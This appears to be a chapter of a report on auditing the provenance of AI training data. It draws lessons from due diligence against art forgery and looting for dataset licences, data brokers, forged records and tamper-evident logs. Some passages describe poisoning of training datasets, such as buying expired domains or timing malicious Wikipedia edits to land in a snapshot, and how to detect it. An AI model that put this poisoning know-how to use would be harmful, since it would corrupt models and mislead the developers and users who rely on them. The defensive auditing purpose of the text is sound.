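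The annotators gathered every licence reported for a dataset on the hosting sites and in its paper. They then looked for one that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. They classified the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required derivatives to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

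GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, listed no licence for 72, 69 and 70 percent of them respectively. After the re-check, about 30 percent had no licence, so the creators of many datasets had chosen a licence that the sites didn't list. The sites' listings were too permissive in 29, 27 and 16 percent of cases. Mahari and colleagues think people often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

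The breakdown for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, is worse than the headline figures suggest. The site listed 462 of the datasets under terms that allowed commercial use. The annotators confirmed those terms for 176, found non-commercial or academic-only terms for 122, and found no licence for the data for the other 164. A developer who filtered for commercial licences on the site would therefore have relied on a wrong or unsupported listing for most of these datasets.

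Even the corrected labels are the dataset creators' own statements, and a creator can attach a generous licence to text that belongs to someone else. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem by tracing nearly 4,000 datasets back to their sources. The datasets' own licences restricted 21 percent of the text tokens to non-commercial or academic use, but 99.8 percent of the tokens came at least partly from a source with a non-commercial restriction. Often this was because a model had written the text and its provider's terms forbade using the output to build competitors. Courts may not enforce all such terms, so 99.8 percent is not the share of unlawful text. Still, an auditor who checks only the dataset's own licence will miss most of the restrictions on its sources.

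In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether datasets labelled with MIT, Apache or BSD licences included the licence text and a copyright notice. These licences let people reuse material freely if they keep both. Of 1,015 such datasets, only 3.5 percent included the full licence text, and 2.3 percent had both the text and a notice. Among software applications on GitHub, 74.2 percent had both. A missing file doesn't mean that the dataset's creator objects to reuse, and many creators probably just ticked a box on the upload form. But it leaves later users with only the label as evidence that reuse is allowed.

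### Consent on the web

Web pages rarely come with a licence. Site owners state their wishes in terms of service and in a robots.txt file, which lists which automated crawlers may visit which pages. The Initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of about 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using monthly copies from the Internet Archive for January 2016 to April 2024.

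In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5 to 7 percent overall and 20 to 33 percent among the largest domains. Terms of service restricted about half of all tokens in some way. A site's terms often conflicted with its robots.txt. On 4.5 percent of websites, owners mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognize as its own, but not the name it does use.

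For an audit, the method matters more than the percentages. The right evidence is the archived robots.txt closest to the day of the crawl. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so a block that a newspaper added in 2023 does not show that the crawler ignored the newspaper's wishes in 2019. An empty file from 2019 does not show that the newspaper agreed to AI training either, because few publishers had thought about it by then. Longpre and colleagues do not treat silence as consent, and they excluded domains whose files were missing from the archive.

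A single check is unlikely to find every data owner's refusal. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) searched a large collection of web images for refusals, using signals such as copyright notices, watermarks and image metadata. Each method found a largely different set of images.

In the worked example, the evidence for permission is much weaker than the evidence for dates. Anyone can check permission for the code, which makes up 12 percent of the tokens, if the collection includes its licence files. The auditor can privately confirm permission for another 14 percent from the newspaper's contract. The web pages have perfect dates but, at best, no recorded objection to their use. The broker has supplied no evidence of permission for the forum posts, and permission for the exercises depends on the terms of the model that generated them.

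### What the standard forms record

Developers have plenty of forms for recording this information. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, covers why someone made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. A person has to read each datasheet, which becomes impractical when a model trains on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore generate "data provenance cards", which put sources, licences and creators into a structured file that software can search and combine.

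Other formats are built for software from the start. *SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific datasets, uses several of them. It records files, the processing steps that produced them, and the people or programs responsible using PROV-O, a vocabulary from the web's main standards body. Each file gets a hash. The tool checks the licence against SPDX, a registry of standard licence names, and copies it into Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets.

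These checks catch missing fields, misspelled licences and files that have changed since someone wrote the record. They don't establish that the record was ever correct. A licence passes the SPDX check if its name is on the list, whether or not the rights holder granted it. A false collection date passes if it is in the correct format, and a hash can match even if the file didn't come from the recorded source. Jewitt and colleagues similarly criticise datasheets and software inventories for assuming that licence information exists and is reliable.

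Documentation scores have the same weakness. *TEDI* (2025) compares datasets using a long list of indicators, most of which begin "Does the document mention", so a developer can score well by mentioning every item without proving that any of the information is true.

The forms would be more useful to an auditor if each claim had two extra fields, one for who can check it and one for where the evidence is. For the web pages in the example, the evidence field for "collected by December 2021" would link to a list of dump names and record identifiers. For the forum posts, it would hold one invoice from August 2024.

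## Checking the supplier and the source before acquisition

The forum posts in the worked example came with a single invoice from August 2024. By the time an auditor arrives two years later, the broker may have gone out of business or thrown out its files. The best time to ask for records is before paying, while the supplier still wants the sale. Lawyers call a buyer's checks at this stage due diligence. In the art trade, these checks can also help the buyer in court if the object turns out to be stolen.

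### What a diligent buyer gets

The best-known version of the defence is in a 1995 treaty on stolen and illegally exported cultural objects. UNESCO asked UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on private law, to draft the treaty because the 1970 convention left most claims to be settled through diplomacy.

Under Article 3, anyone holding a stolen object must return it, even if they bought it honestly, unless the time limit for a claim has passed. Article 4 entitles the holder to "fair and reasonable compensation" if they neither knew nor should have known about the theft and can prove they exercised due diligence when acquiring the object. UNIDROIT notes in its overview of the treaty that fair compensation need not equal the price paid, so a diligent buyer loses the object and may not recover the full price. A museum that receives the object as a bequest has the same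 duties as a buyer.

Article 4 tells courts to consider all the circumstances of the purchase and names several. Most of them carry over to data.

| Factor in Article 4 | Question about an antiquity | Question about a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the parties | Has this dealer handled looted objects before? | Who owns the broker, and what else have they sold? |
| Price | Is it far below the price of similar objects with good papers? | Is it too low to cover the licences the supplier claims to have bought? |
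| Registers of stolen objects | Did the buyer search the ones within reach? | Did the developer search lists of pirated, withdrawn or poisoned files? |
| Other documents and information | Did the buyer ask for export licences and old invoices? | Did the developer ask for crawl logs, contracts and hashes? |
| Agencies and other reasonable steps | Did the buyer contact the country of origin? | Did the developer contact the website or publisher? |

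The committee that approved the Asten bell would have done poorly on the last row, since it never asked the Cambodian government.

When a thief sells to an honest buyer, either the buyer or the original owner has to bear the loss. According to UNIDROIT, the drafters asked which rule would do more to reduce trafficking, and put the burden on the buyer because that gives buyers a reason to ask questions. They also expected the final purchaser to be the only person the authorities were likely to catch. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, who are easier to find and better able to pay than a small scraping firm that can disappear within months.

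### Countries that protect the buyer

In England and most of the United States, a thief cannot pass on ownership, so even a careful buyer usually loses to the original owner, subject to time limits. Prott (1996) notes that many other legal systems presume that a purchaser acted in good faith, and some make an honest buyer the owner. In the English case *Winkworth v Christie's*, thieves stole Japanese artworks from a collector in England and sold them in Italy to a man who later sent them to London for auction. The judge ruled in 1979 that Italian law governed the sale, and Italian law can give an honest buyer good title. A seller of stolen art therefore has a reason to pass it through such a country first.

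The 1995 treaty would close that route if the main market countries joined. It had 56 contracting states in March 2026, according to UNIDROIT's *International Protection of Cultural Property* (2026), but they did not include France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or the United States. UNIDROIT's *International Protection of Cultural Property* (2025) explains some of the resistance. French antique dealers campaigned against ratification because automatic return would undermine their civil code's presumption of good faith. The Dutch government objected to the same rule and to a fifty-year limit on claims, which it considered too heavy a burden on the trade. Automatic return is the treaty's central feature, so better publicity is unlikely to overcome these objections.

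The treaty has had more influence as a checklist. *The UNIDROIT 1995 Convention*, a legal article on the two treaties, describes the convention's diligence test as a benchmark that others now use outside the treaty, particularly in the European Union.

### The EU's import rules

Since 28 June 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/880* (2019) has required a licence to import archaeological finds and pieces of dismembered monuments more than 250 years old into the EU, whatever their value. For most other categories, including paintings and manuscripts, it requires just a signed statement, and only if the item is more than 200 years old and worth at least €18,000. The rules do not cover objects made or discovered inside the EU.

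An applicant for a licence has to prove that the object left its country of origin legally, or that no export law applied at the time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1079* (2021) also requires a signed declaration that the applicant has exercised "all due diligence". Supporting evidence can include customs papers, insurance documents, sworn statements and old photographs. Officials decide how much weight to give each item, and have 90 days to rule on the application once it is complete. An importer who needs only a statement signs a similar declaration and keeps the evidence in case customs officers ask for it.

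An exception covers objects that left their country of origin before 24 April 1972 and objects whose country of origin nobody can reliably determine. For these, the importer can instead show legal export from the last country where the object spent more than five years. In an interview in *‘About to throw a wrench in the market’* (Brady, 2025), the art lawyer Pierre Valentin predicted that some owners would be tempted to keep objects in an export-friendly country for five years. The regulation does not count time spent in transit or temporary use toward the five years, but an owner can easily describe storage as something else.

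Valentin mainly complained that the rules presume guilt. Nobody had to keep export licences once the objects had left, so owners threw them away, and many honest owners now have no licence to show. This objection is fair for an antiquity that left Egypt in 1950, but much weaker for data that a broker collected in 2024, when storing a crawl log cost almost nothing. A developer may still need to make allowances for older archives.

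Early experience suggests that the rules discourage trade without necessarily improving the evidence. Shaw (2026) reported in *New rules on importing cultural artefacts create headaches at Tefaf Maastricht* that a licence application from November was still waiting in March, whereas importers usually received their statements online immediately. One London gallery left its Egyptian amulets at home because it would have spent €900 on administration for an object worth €1,000. A dealer expected colleagues to bring more objects of European origin, which are exempt. ILAB, the international league of antiquarian booksellers, relays Commission data showing very few licence applications in the first six months. That could mean that the rules are deterring imports of looted objects, that they are deterring honest dealers, or that many people have not heard of them.

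Under Article 4(3) of the regulation, a licence is not evidence of lawful provenance or ownership. The trade tends to give it more weight than that, and a dealer may well mention it in a catalogue, but it records only an official's decision on the papers submitted.

### Why a clean register search proves little

Buyers routinely search databases of stolen art, such as Interpol's and that of the Art Loss Register, a private company in London. These list only objects that someone has reported missing, so they omit a vase that was underground until looters found it. UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention* acknowledges that states cannot produce inventories of secretly excavated finds, and recommends that they instead declare ownership of everything still in the ground. Such a declaration helps a government claim an object later, but it does not give buyers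 a record to search.

A clean search result can be weak evidence that an object is legitimate, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose dealers offer a museum 100 antiquities. Thieves stole 5 from known collections, looters secretly dug up 20, and the other 75 are legitimate. A search of the register identifies 4 of the 5 stolen objects and none of the 20 looted ones. The museum rejects those 4. Of the 96 objects with clean results, 21 are illicit, so the search has reduced the share of illicit objects from 25 percent to about 22 percent.

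The search was still worth doing because it found four stolen objects cheaply. It becomes harmful when the museum files the certificate as proof of lawful origin and stops investigating.

### Buyers who had warnings

Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops, had much more information than a clean search provides. Its owners were collecting for what became the Museum of the Bible in Washington. In December 2010 the company agreed to buy more than 5,500 ancient objects, including clay tablets and seals, for $1.6 million. Two months earlier, its hired expert on cultural property law had warned that such objects might have come from looted sites in Iraq.

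American prosecutors later listed further warnings in a civil complaint. Hobby Lobby had received conflicting accounts of where the objects had been stored. Its representatives had not met or spoken to the dealer who supposedly owned them, and they sent the money to seven personal bank accounts in other people's names. Shippers labelled packages as tile samples. In 2017 the company agreed to give up thousands of objects and pay $3 million. It said it had been new to the field and should have asked more questions.

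The company had paid for good advice and then bought anyway. Hiring an expert therefore does little good unless somebody has the authority to stop a purchase when the answers are bad.

By contrast, the papers of Phoenix Ancient Art, a gallery in Geneva, looked good. Thompson (2026), in *Why Do So Many Museums Hold a Convicted Antiquity Dealer’s Treasures?*, quotes the gallery's claim to follow the trade's "most vigorous and stringent procedures of due diligence". In 2023 a Geneva court convicted Ali Aboutaam, the main figure behind the gallery, in a case that involved forged ownership papers. Since 2021 the Manhattan District Attorney's office has taken nine Phoenix objects, worth nearly $5 million, from the Metropolitan Museum. One of them, a Roman portrait bust, went back to Türkiye in February 2026. Thompson found many other Phoenix objects still in a dozen other American museums.

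The museums accepted those works partly on the gallery's word, which is now much less reliable, so each object needs new evidence from another source. A sale by the gallery does not by itself make a work illicit. Boxer, in *Beyond “Due Diligence”*, argues that leading museums have tended to check provenance in response to scandals and prosecutors rather than as a continuing duty. After a seizure in New York, every other Phoenix customer should have rechecked its records.

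### A procedure for buying data

A developer can avoid much of this by deciding in advance what it needs to see. We can test this approach on the broker's forum posts from the worked example, with a few more invented details. The broker offers 10 million posts and says they all date from 2019 or earlier.

The developer should start with the people who own and run the broker, because a company name is easy to change. Thompson describes how Aboutaam had earlier registered a Canadian firm that received Syrian mosaics, which the authorities seized. Press reports on the seizure did not mention him. He dissolved the firm and incorporated Phoenix in Geneva, and only someone who read court filings and company registrations would have connected the two firms. The developer should search the same kinds of records for the broker's owners and their earlier companies. It should also check that whoever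 receives the money is the party that claims to own the data.

The developer should next trace the posts back to their first collection. The broker says it bought them from a reseller, which bought them from a scraping firm, which copied them from the forum in 2019. The developer needs the names, date, contract and, ideally, a list of file hashes for each step. It should contact the scraping firm and the forum directly, because the broker's own records can't independently confirm its account. If the reseller refuses to identify the scraping firm, the developer can still buy the posts, but it should record that their documented history begins with the reseller.

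A developer should pause the purchase when it finds warning signs such as conflicting accounts of where the files came from, a price below the cost of the licences, a collection date just before a published cut-off, payment to an unrelated person, or pressure to close the deal before anyone can look at the files. The purchase should resume only when someone other than the supplier has explained them. None of these signs proves dishonesty. Confidentiality agreements are common, and a broker might have a legitimate reason to hide its source. In that case, the developer can ask an outside lawyer to read the contract and confirm what it covers without revealing the supplier's name.

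The developer should then check the material against lists of known bad data, including the files named in copyright suits over pirated books, datasets withdrawn by their makers, and known poisoned files. The check should cover near-copies as well as exact matches. Even then, it has the same weakness as the art registers, because nobody can list a poisoned page before someone finds it. The log should give the date and version of each list, and the developer should repeat the check as the lists grow.

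Before paying, the developer should draw its own sample of posts from the full delivery. A few hundred posts are usually enough to reveal a common problem, such as frequent mentions of events from after 2019, which would disprove the broker's date. A random sample is bad at finding rare problems. If n is the size of the sample and k of the N posts are malicious, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

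1 − e^(−nk/N).

If 200 of the 10 million posts are malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them. The developer should therefore also check where malicious posts are most likely, such as in posts from new accounts, long passages repeated under different names, and text that forum readers could not have seen.

If a review team turns data down, it should record the refusal, the reasons and the hashes of the files, so that another team doesn't buy the same data from a different broker. Similarly, under the EU's licensing system, a member state that rejects an application has to tell the others why, and an importer who applies again has to disclose the rejection. Competing AI developers would need legal advice before sharing a list of refusals, since a wrong entry could ruin a supplier. Even a private list is useful to an auditor, who should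 be suspicious if a team has approved all of its last 400 sources.

The last duty begins after the purchase. If the developer learns two years later that the broker forged a contract for an unrelated archive, it should identify everything it ever obtained from that broker, from companies with the same owners, and from resellers that used them. It should also find translations, summaries and quiz questions that models wrote from the posts, which may appear in the manifest under other names. This is quick if the manifest records every supplier in the chain and close to impossible otherwise. The developer should stop using the affected sources in new training runs until it has independent evidence for them. The EU system has a limited version of this, alerting the authorities in other member states when a licence is revoked.

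An honest mistake shouldn't have the same consequences as a forgery. The checks of licence labels showed that errors are common in datasets whose makers didn't intend to deceive anyone. A wrong licence on one dataset is a reason to check that supplier's other licences, while a forged contract casts doubt on everything the supplier said.

No developer can do all this for every source. Free datasets are a particular problem because an engineer can download one without involving the purchasing department. The developer could follow the EU's division and require full checks for risky kinds of data at any size, and a signed statement for other data above some size threshold. Data from brokers and text that anonymous users can edit would count as risky. The threshold should count tokens as they occur in training, as the shares in the worked example did.

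### Would a legal safe harbour help?

Under American copyright law, an honest mistake about permission generally doesn't excuse copying, although it can reduce the damages. Lawmakers could go further by creating a safe harbour, a rule that limits a developer's liability if it can prove that it made certain checks. The best argument for one is that it would give developers a reason to keep records. At present, a developer that investigates its suppliers and writes down its doubts creates evidence for a future plaintiff, whereas under a safe harbour the same file could support its defence.

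How well this works depends on what the developer has to prove and how much protection it gets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a source has a 10 percent chance of being unlawful, and that an unlawful source has a 40 percent chance of being discovered, in which case the developer pays $50 million. A real check costs $300,000 and catches 70 percent of unlawful sources, while filling in a form costs $20,000 and catches none. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, excluding the value of any source the developer turns down.

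| Developer's choice | No safe harbour | Full immunity for a completed form | Liability cut to $20 million for a proven check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| Fill in the form only | $2.02m | $0.02m | $2.02m |
| Make a real check | $0.90m | $0.30m | $0.54m |

With no safe harbour, the real check is the cheapest choice. If completing a form grants immunity, the developer saves $280,000 by not looking. Under the third version, the real check is the cheapest choice again, and it is more attractive than with no safe harbour. This version also follows the logic of Article 4, because a diligent developer still owes the rights holder something.

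The result changes if unlawful sources are rarely discovered. At a 2 percent chance of discovery, doing nothing costs an expected $100,000, while a real check costs about $312,000 even with the reduced liability. Reducing a penalty has little effect on a developer that doesn't expect to pay it. Low rates of discovery are plausible because copying leaves the original untouched and most corpora are secret, so a safe harbour would need random inspections alongside it.

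The art trade shows how easily such a system turns into form-filling. Herman (2026), in *Is art market regulation too much of a ‘good thing’?*, reports that the British tax authority fined more than 200 art businesses under money-laundering rules between 2022 and September 2025. The businesses were fined for failing to register or report changes, and one also for neglecting its risk assessments and staff training, but none for laundering money. The rules may still have deterred some criminals, and a court jailed one London dealer for failing to report suspicions. But missing registrations are much easier to find than laundered money, so inspectors with limited time will tend to find those instead. Valentin expects a similar temptation with EU importer statements, which someone who doesn't know an object's history can sign in the hope that customs officers never ask.

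Several conditions would make a data safe harbour harder to abuse. Inspectors should choose sources at random and repeat the checks on the original files. Diligence records should carry reliable timestamps, as the steps of an EU licence application do, so that a developer can't write them after it is sued. A developer that ignored an unexplained warning when buying, as Hobby Lobby did, should get no protection, however complete its paperwork. A developer should also lose protection if it learns that a supplier was dishonest and keeps using the data.

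Meeting these conditions costs money, which would burden small developers most. Some would probably do as the dealers at Maastricht did and stick to material that is easy to document. For training data, that means large publishers' archives, which are mostly in widely spoken languages. A forum in a minority language might be left out because it has no one able to sign a contract. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by accepting simpler evidence for small, low-risk sources and paying for shared checks of public datasets.

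Avoiding liability is only part of the reason to check. A court can reduce what a developer owes a publisher if the developer was careful, but poisoned text affects a model the same way no matter how carefully the developer bought it.

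## Detecting forged, altered and planted records

A developer could follow every step of the buying procedure and still accept a forged contract, and an auditor could then grade that contract as good private support. Investigators have exposed false papers in several well-known art cases. The four below differ in what the forgers changed and in what revealed the forgery.

| Case | Was the object genuine? | What was false | What exposed it |
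|---|---|---|---|
| John Drewe, jailed in 1999 | No | Catalogues and a photograph planted in libraries and archives | A duplicate catalogue, and originals that an archivist couldn't find |
| Frederick Schultz, lost his appeal in 2003 | Yes | A whole collection, with labels to match | An accomplice's testimony and letters |
| The Metropolitan Museum's gilded coffin, returned in 2019 | Yes | A 1971 export licence | An informant, errors on the licence and evidence from Egypt |
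| Andrew Crowley, jailed in 2026 | Probably not | Invoices dated 1976 | Doubts at Sotheby's, then a printer and typeface too new for the date |

### Four sets of false papers

Drewe sold paintings that John Myatt had made in the style of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and others. *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) describes the fakes as sloppy work in household paint. It also describes a Nicholson expert who doubted one picture but decided he must be mistaken when he saw its papers.

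Houghton ran the Tate's library and archive. Drewe had given the Tate £20,000 for cataloguing, and he became a registered reader there and at the National Art Library. He added a photograph of a fake Giacometti to an album of works that a gallery had handled in the 1950s, and replaced at least three exhibition catalogues with forgeries. Staff were watching for theft and did not expect readers to plant material.

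A dealer who looked up one of these catalogues would have found the painting listed in a national collection. But the National Art Library happened to own a second, genuine copy of one of them. According to the V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016), the genuine copy listed one Giacometti and had no pictures, while Drewe's listed three and illustrated one. The Tate's archivist could not find the originals of some photocopies that sellers had shown to dealers. She first blamed misfiling or theft, then began to suspect that the originals had never existed. No one acted on her reports, because she had no concrete evidence connecting Drewe with the forgeries.

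Schultz, a New York dealer, helped invent a provenance without tampering with an archive. In 1991 Jonathan Tokeley Parry showed him a photograph of an ancient head of the pharaoh Amenhotep III, which Parry had smuggled out of Egypt. The two men claimed it came from an English collection they had made up, the "Thomas Alcock Collection". ARCA's *United States v. Shultz* (2017), a case summary from an association that studies art crime, reports that in their story a relative of Parry's had brought the head out of Egypt in the 1920s. Parry made fake labels to match that decade and restored the head with a method popular at the time.

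The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in the case, *Schutz v. United States*, recounts that Schultz sold the head for $1.2 million in 1992. When a later owner heard that Egypt was pursuing it and asked for more details, Schultz supplied none. The labels do not seem to have exposed the men. Parry testified at Schultz's trial, and their letters, partly in code, showed that they knew the risk. A buyer could have asked for any record of the Alcock collection that someone else had made before 1991, such as an insurance list or a loan document.

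The Metropolitan Museum of Art bought the gilded coffin of a priest named Nedjemankh in 2017. In *The Department of Egyptian Art Annals* (2018), the museum explains that the purchase took more than a year, partly because of "a careful study of its 1971 export license", but the licence was forged. Bab Msr's *Antiquities in transit* (2025), an investigation by an Egyptian news site, lists four signs that it was forged. The licence had two dates of issue, in 1961 and 1971, and part of the date was in blue handwriting. Its stamp read "AR Egypt" at a time when Egyptian stamps read "UAR", for United Arab Republic. It also lacked the signature of the head of the antiquities service.

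These signs were visible without laboratory tests, but they did not prompt the investigation. The Atlantic's *The Antiquities Cop* (2021) traces it to a phone call between a Manhattan prosecutor and a smuggler turned informant. Archaeology's *Metropolitan Museum Repatriates Gilded Coffin to Egypt* (2019) reports that the Egyptian government provided the evidence that the licence was forged. Asking the office that supposedly issued a document whether it is genuine is usually more useful than studying the document for longer.

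Investigators linked the coffin to the family of Serop Simonian, a Hamburg dealer who denies trafficking. On 24 August 2026 a Hamburg court convicted two of his children of money laundering. *Alleged antiquities smuggler's children convicted of money laundering in Germany* (Noce, 2026) reports that the court confiscated €32 million and, for lack of evidence, dropped a further charge that the son had trafficked stolen goods with a gang. Both children have appealed. The objects that the court mentioned, including a stela with Tutankhamun's name, went to a museum in the United Arab Emirates, so the ruling does not settle anything about the coffin's licence. The first European judgment on the family's dealings came more than seven years after the coffin was seized. An auditor who waits for a court to declare a supplier's papers false will usually be too late.

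The stela's papers mixed real and doubtful names. According to them, the Cairo dealer Habib Tawadros sold it in 1933 to Johannes Behrens, a German naval officer. Tawadros existed, and the Egyptian Museum bought about 64 objects from him in the 1940s. But *The Ancient Egyptian Treasures of a German Sailor* (2025), a report by the investigative reporting network OCCRP, describes how the Egyptologist Marc Gabolde searched public records and found no sign of Behrens. That doesn't prove Behrens never existed. Still, each name in a chain of ownership needs its own check, because a buyer who checked only Tawadros would have been reassured.

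*Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud* (Pryor, 2026) reports that Crowley offered Sotheby's four stone figures that he said he had inherited from his grandfather, with invoices dated 1976 that named a real London dealer. Sotheby's noticed inconsistencies and contacted the police in October 2022. Forensic examiners found that the invoices had been printed with technology that did not exist in the 1970s, in a typeface that dated from 2001. Crowley pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. The judge seems to have accepted that he believed the figures were ancient, although expert evidence suggested they were not. People forge papers even for things they think are genuine, and an engineer might invent a missing licence record for data that the developer was entitled to use.

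### What each check can catch

Looking for anachronisms takes little effort and needs nobody's cooperation, but it catches only careless forgers. Drewe used a typewriter of the right age. A document without anachronisms could still be the work of a competent forger.

Contacting the issuer catches more, provided the auditor finds the issuer's address independently of the papers. This check fails if the issuer has closed or if someone has tampered with its files, as Drewe did.

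An independent copy is the best protection against tampering, because the forger has to find and change every copy. The National Art Library happened to have a duplicate, but developers can deliberately make copies at little cost.

An auditor can use all three checks on the invented corpus from the worked example, where 14 percent of the tokens depended on a newspaper's delivery log from March 2022. The auditor should look in the log for software versions or file formats that appeared after that month, then ask the newspaper for its own copy and compare the hashes. If the newspaper and the developer both benefit from an early date, their agreement is weaker evidence, and the auditor should ask whether the company that hosted the transfer kept a backup from that spring.

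### False records in a corpus

A record can also become false after someone has checked it, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately. If the owner of a web domain let it lapse, the next owner controlled what later users received. Carlini's team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets. They also warned that Wikipedia's periodic snapshots could preserve a malicious edit even if editors removed it soon afterwards.

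The team told the datasets' maintainers, several of whom then published hashes so that users could reject changed files. The danger is smaller for text from Common Crawl, because everyone downloads the same stored copy, but it returns whenever a developer fetches pages afresh from someone else's list. An auditor can compare a sample of those pages with archived copies from the date of the list. Most differences will be innocent updates, so the auditor can look first at domains that changed hands after that date. For Wikipedia, the auditor can check whether editors reversed a change shortly after the snapshot.

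A false licence label resembles the coffin's licence. Audits of dataset licences mostly found what looked like mistakes, but an auditor can't tell from a label alone whether its author was careless or dishonest. The auditor should check the licence with the rights holder and look at earlier versions of the dataset's page. If the licence changed from non-commercial to commercial a week before a sale, the supplier should be able to produce the message in which the rights holder agreed to the change.

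Suppliers may also pass off model-written text as human, since buyers want human text and models produce theirs cheaply. Software that detects AI writing makes too many errors to settle the origin of a single post, but it can give a useful estimate for a whole delivery. Let f be the share of posts that the detector flags, a the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, and b the share of model-written posts that it correctly flags. Then

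estimated model-written share = (f − a) / (b − a).

Suppose the detector flags 9 percent of the broker's forum posts. In the auditor's tests, it flags 1 percent of posts that the Internet Archive saved from the same forum before ChatGPT, and 81 percent of a set of chatbot posts in a similar style. The estimated share of model-written posts is (9 − 1) / (81 − 1), or 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the broker's claim that every post dates from 2019 or earlier. If the supplier used a model unfamiliar to the detector or had people edit the text, the detector catches less than 81 percent of the model-written posts, and their true share is higher than the estimate. An individual flag is much weaker evidence when model-written text is rare. If such text made up only 0.1 percent of the posts, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

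A manifest that omits a source is harder to detect, because there is no suspicious document to examine. To find omissions, an auditor has to choose files from the developer's training storage and look for each in the manifest. Many auditors would start with the reverse test, choosing entries from the manifest and checking that the files exist, but that can only find invented sources.

The auditor can also compare totals. If the manifest accounts for 9.6 trillion tokens of training and the training logs record 10 trillion, the developer has to explain the other 0.4 trillion. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an unrecorded second pass through the code. The auditor should also check the manifest against payments to data suppliers, which the finance department records for its own purposes. A developer could still hide a source by relabeling its files as web pages, since the totals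 would then agree.

### Making records that are hard to change

The simplest defence is to hash each file when the developer first collects it. The crawler saves the raw page and records its hash with the address and time, so that any later change can be detected. But if the hashes are on the same server as the pages, anyone who replaces a page can also replace its hash. The developer should therefore hash the whole list each day and send that hash to an outside party. This proves that the files existed by that day and have not changed since, but not that the pages were genuine when the crawler saved them.

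A hash can show that a file has changed but not what it used to contain. To see the earlier contents, the auditor needs a full copy in an outside archive. Public web pages may already be in the Internet Archive or Common Crawl, and a developer could deposit licensed material with a library under a confidentiality agreement. Copies can confirm each other only if they come from separate downloads, since two copies of one download share its faults.

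Signed origin data adds the name of someone who vouches for a file. The best-known form is Content Credentials, an open standard from the industry coalition C2PA. A camera maker, software company or publisher writes a statement about where a file came from and how it has changed, adds the file's hash, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Encoding the Past's *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), a talk given to librarians in Wyoming, reports that in May 2026 Google and OpenAI announced new commitments to Content Credentials and to SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI output.

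A valid signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for a statement about that exact file, but not that the statement is true. If Schultz had signed the story of the Alcock collection, the signature would have been valid even though the collection was imaginary. Signatures are useful mainly because the signer can't easily disown the statement later. If one signed statement turns out to be false, the auditor can look up everything else signed with the same key.

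A missing credential means little, because most old files never had one and text extraction usually discards any that a web page carried. A missing watermark is equally weak evidence of human writing, since it rules out only text from the companies that use that watermark.

### Why the record must be made at the time

A developer also needs a record of its own decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log to which people and programs can add entries but whose existing entries nobody can change unnoticed. Each entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it:

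hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the function that computes hashes.

Suppose entry 40 of 500 records that the broker's forum posts arrived in August 2024, and someone changes the date to 2019. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches the one that entry 41 depends on, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the break. However, the log's owner could recompute every later hash to make the altered chain look sound. The owner could also delete the last fifty entries without causing a break. The developer can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone it doesn't control. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping as a way to strengthen the log, but an auditor of pretraining data should insist on it.

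Even then, recomputing the chain can't reveal an entry that was false when it was logged or an event that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that this check shows completeness only "relative to the stored log". Their demonstration software also lets developers register a dataset without a content hash, in which case the entry names the dataset but doesn't establish which files were in it.

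One proposal is to log events as they happen, because investigators usually find the records they need scattered. In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank wants to know which version was running and who had approved it. The answers are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Model cards and datasheets are little help, because staff compile them by hand for a release and they describe only that moment. Under the proposal, software would record technical events automatically, and people would record approvals, waivers and statements about licensing in the same log, with their names and reasons.

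Entries need to be written when data is accepted, as the forum posts show. Someone at the developer accepted them in August 2024 with a single invoice. An entry from that week could have recorded who approved the purchase, which documents the broker refused to provide, and whether the approval covered training or only testing. By 2026 that person may have left, and the remaining colleagues know which answers would help the company. Even honest people tend to fill gaps in their memory with what normally happened.

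A developer with poor records may have to reconstruct them. It should enter the reconstruction under the current date, name the people who supplied it, and attach any surviving documents. Backdating it would make it the same sort of document as Crowley's invoices, even if everything else in it were correct. The auditor can check for backdating by comparing the date in each entry with the date an outside party first received a hash covering it. If an entry describes a purchase in August 2024 but no outside party received its hash until 2026, the auditor should treat it as a record from 2026.

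## Proving that the declared data produced the model

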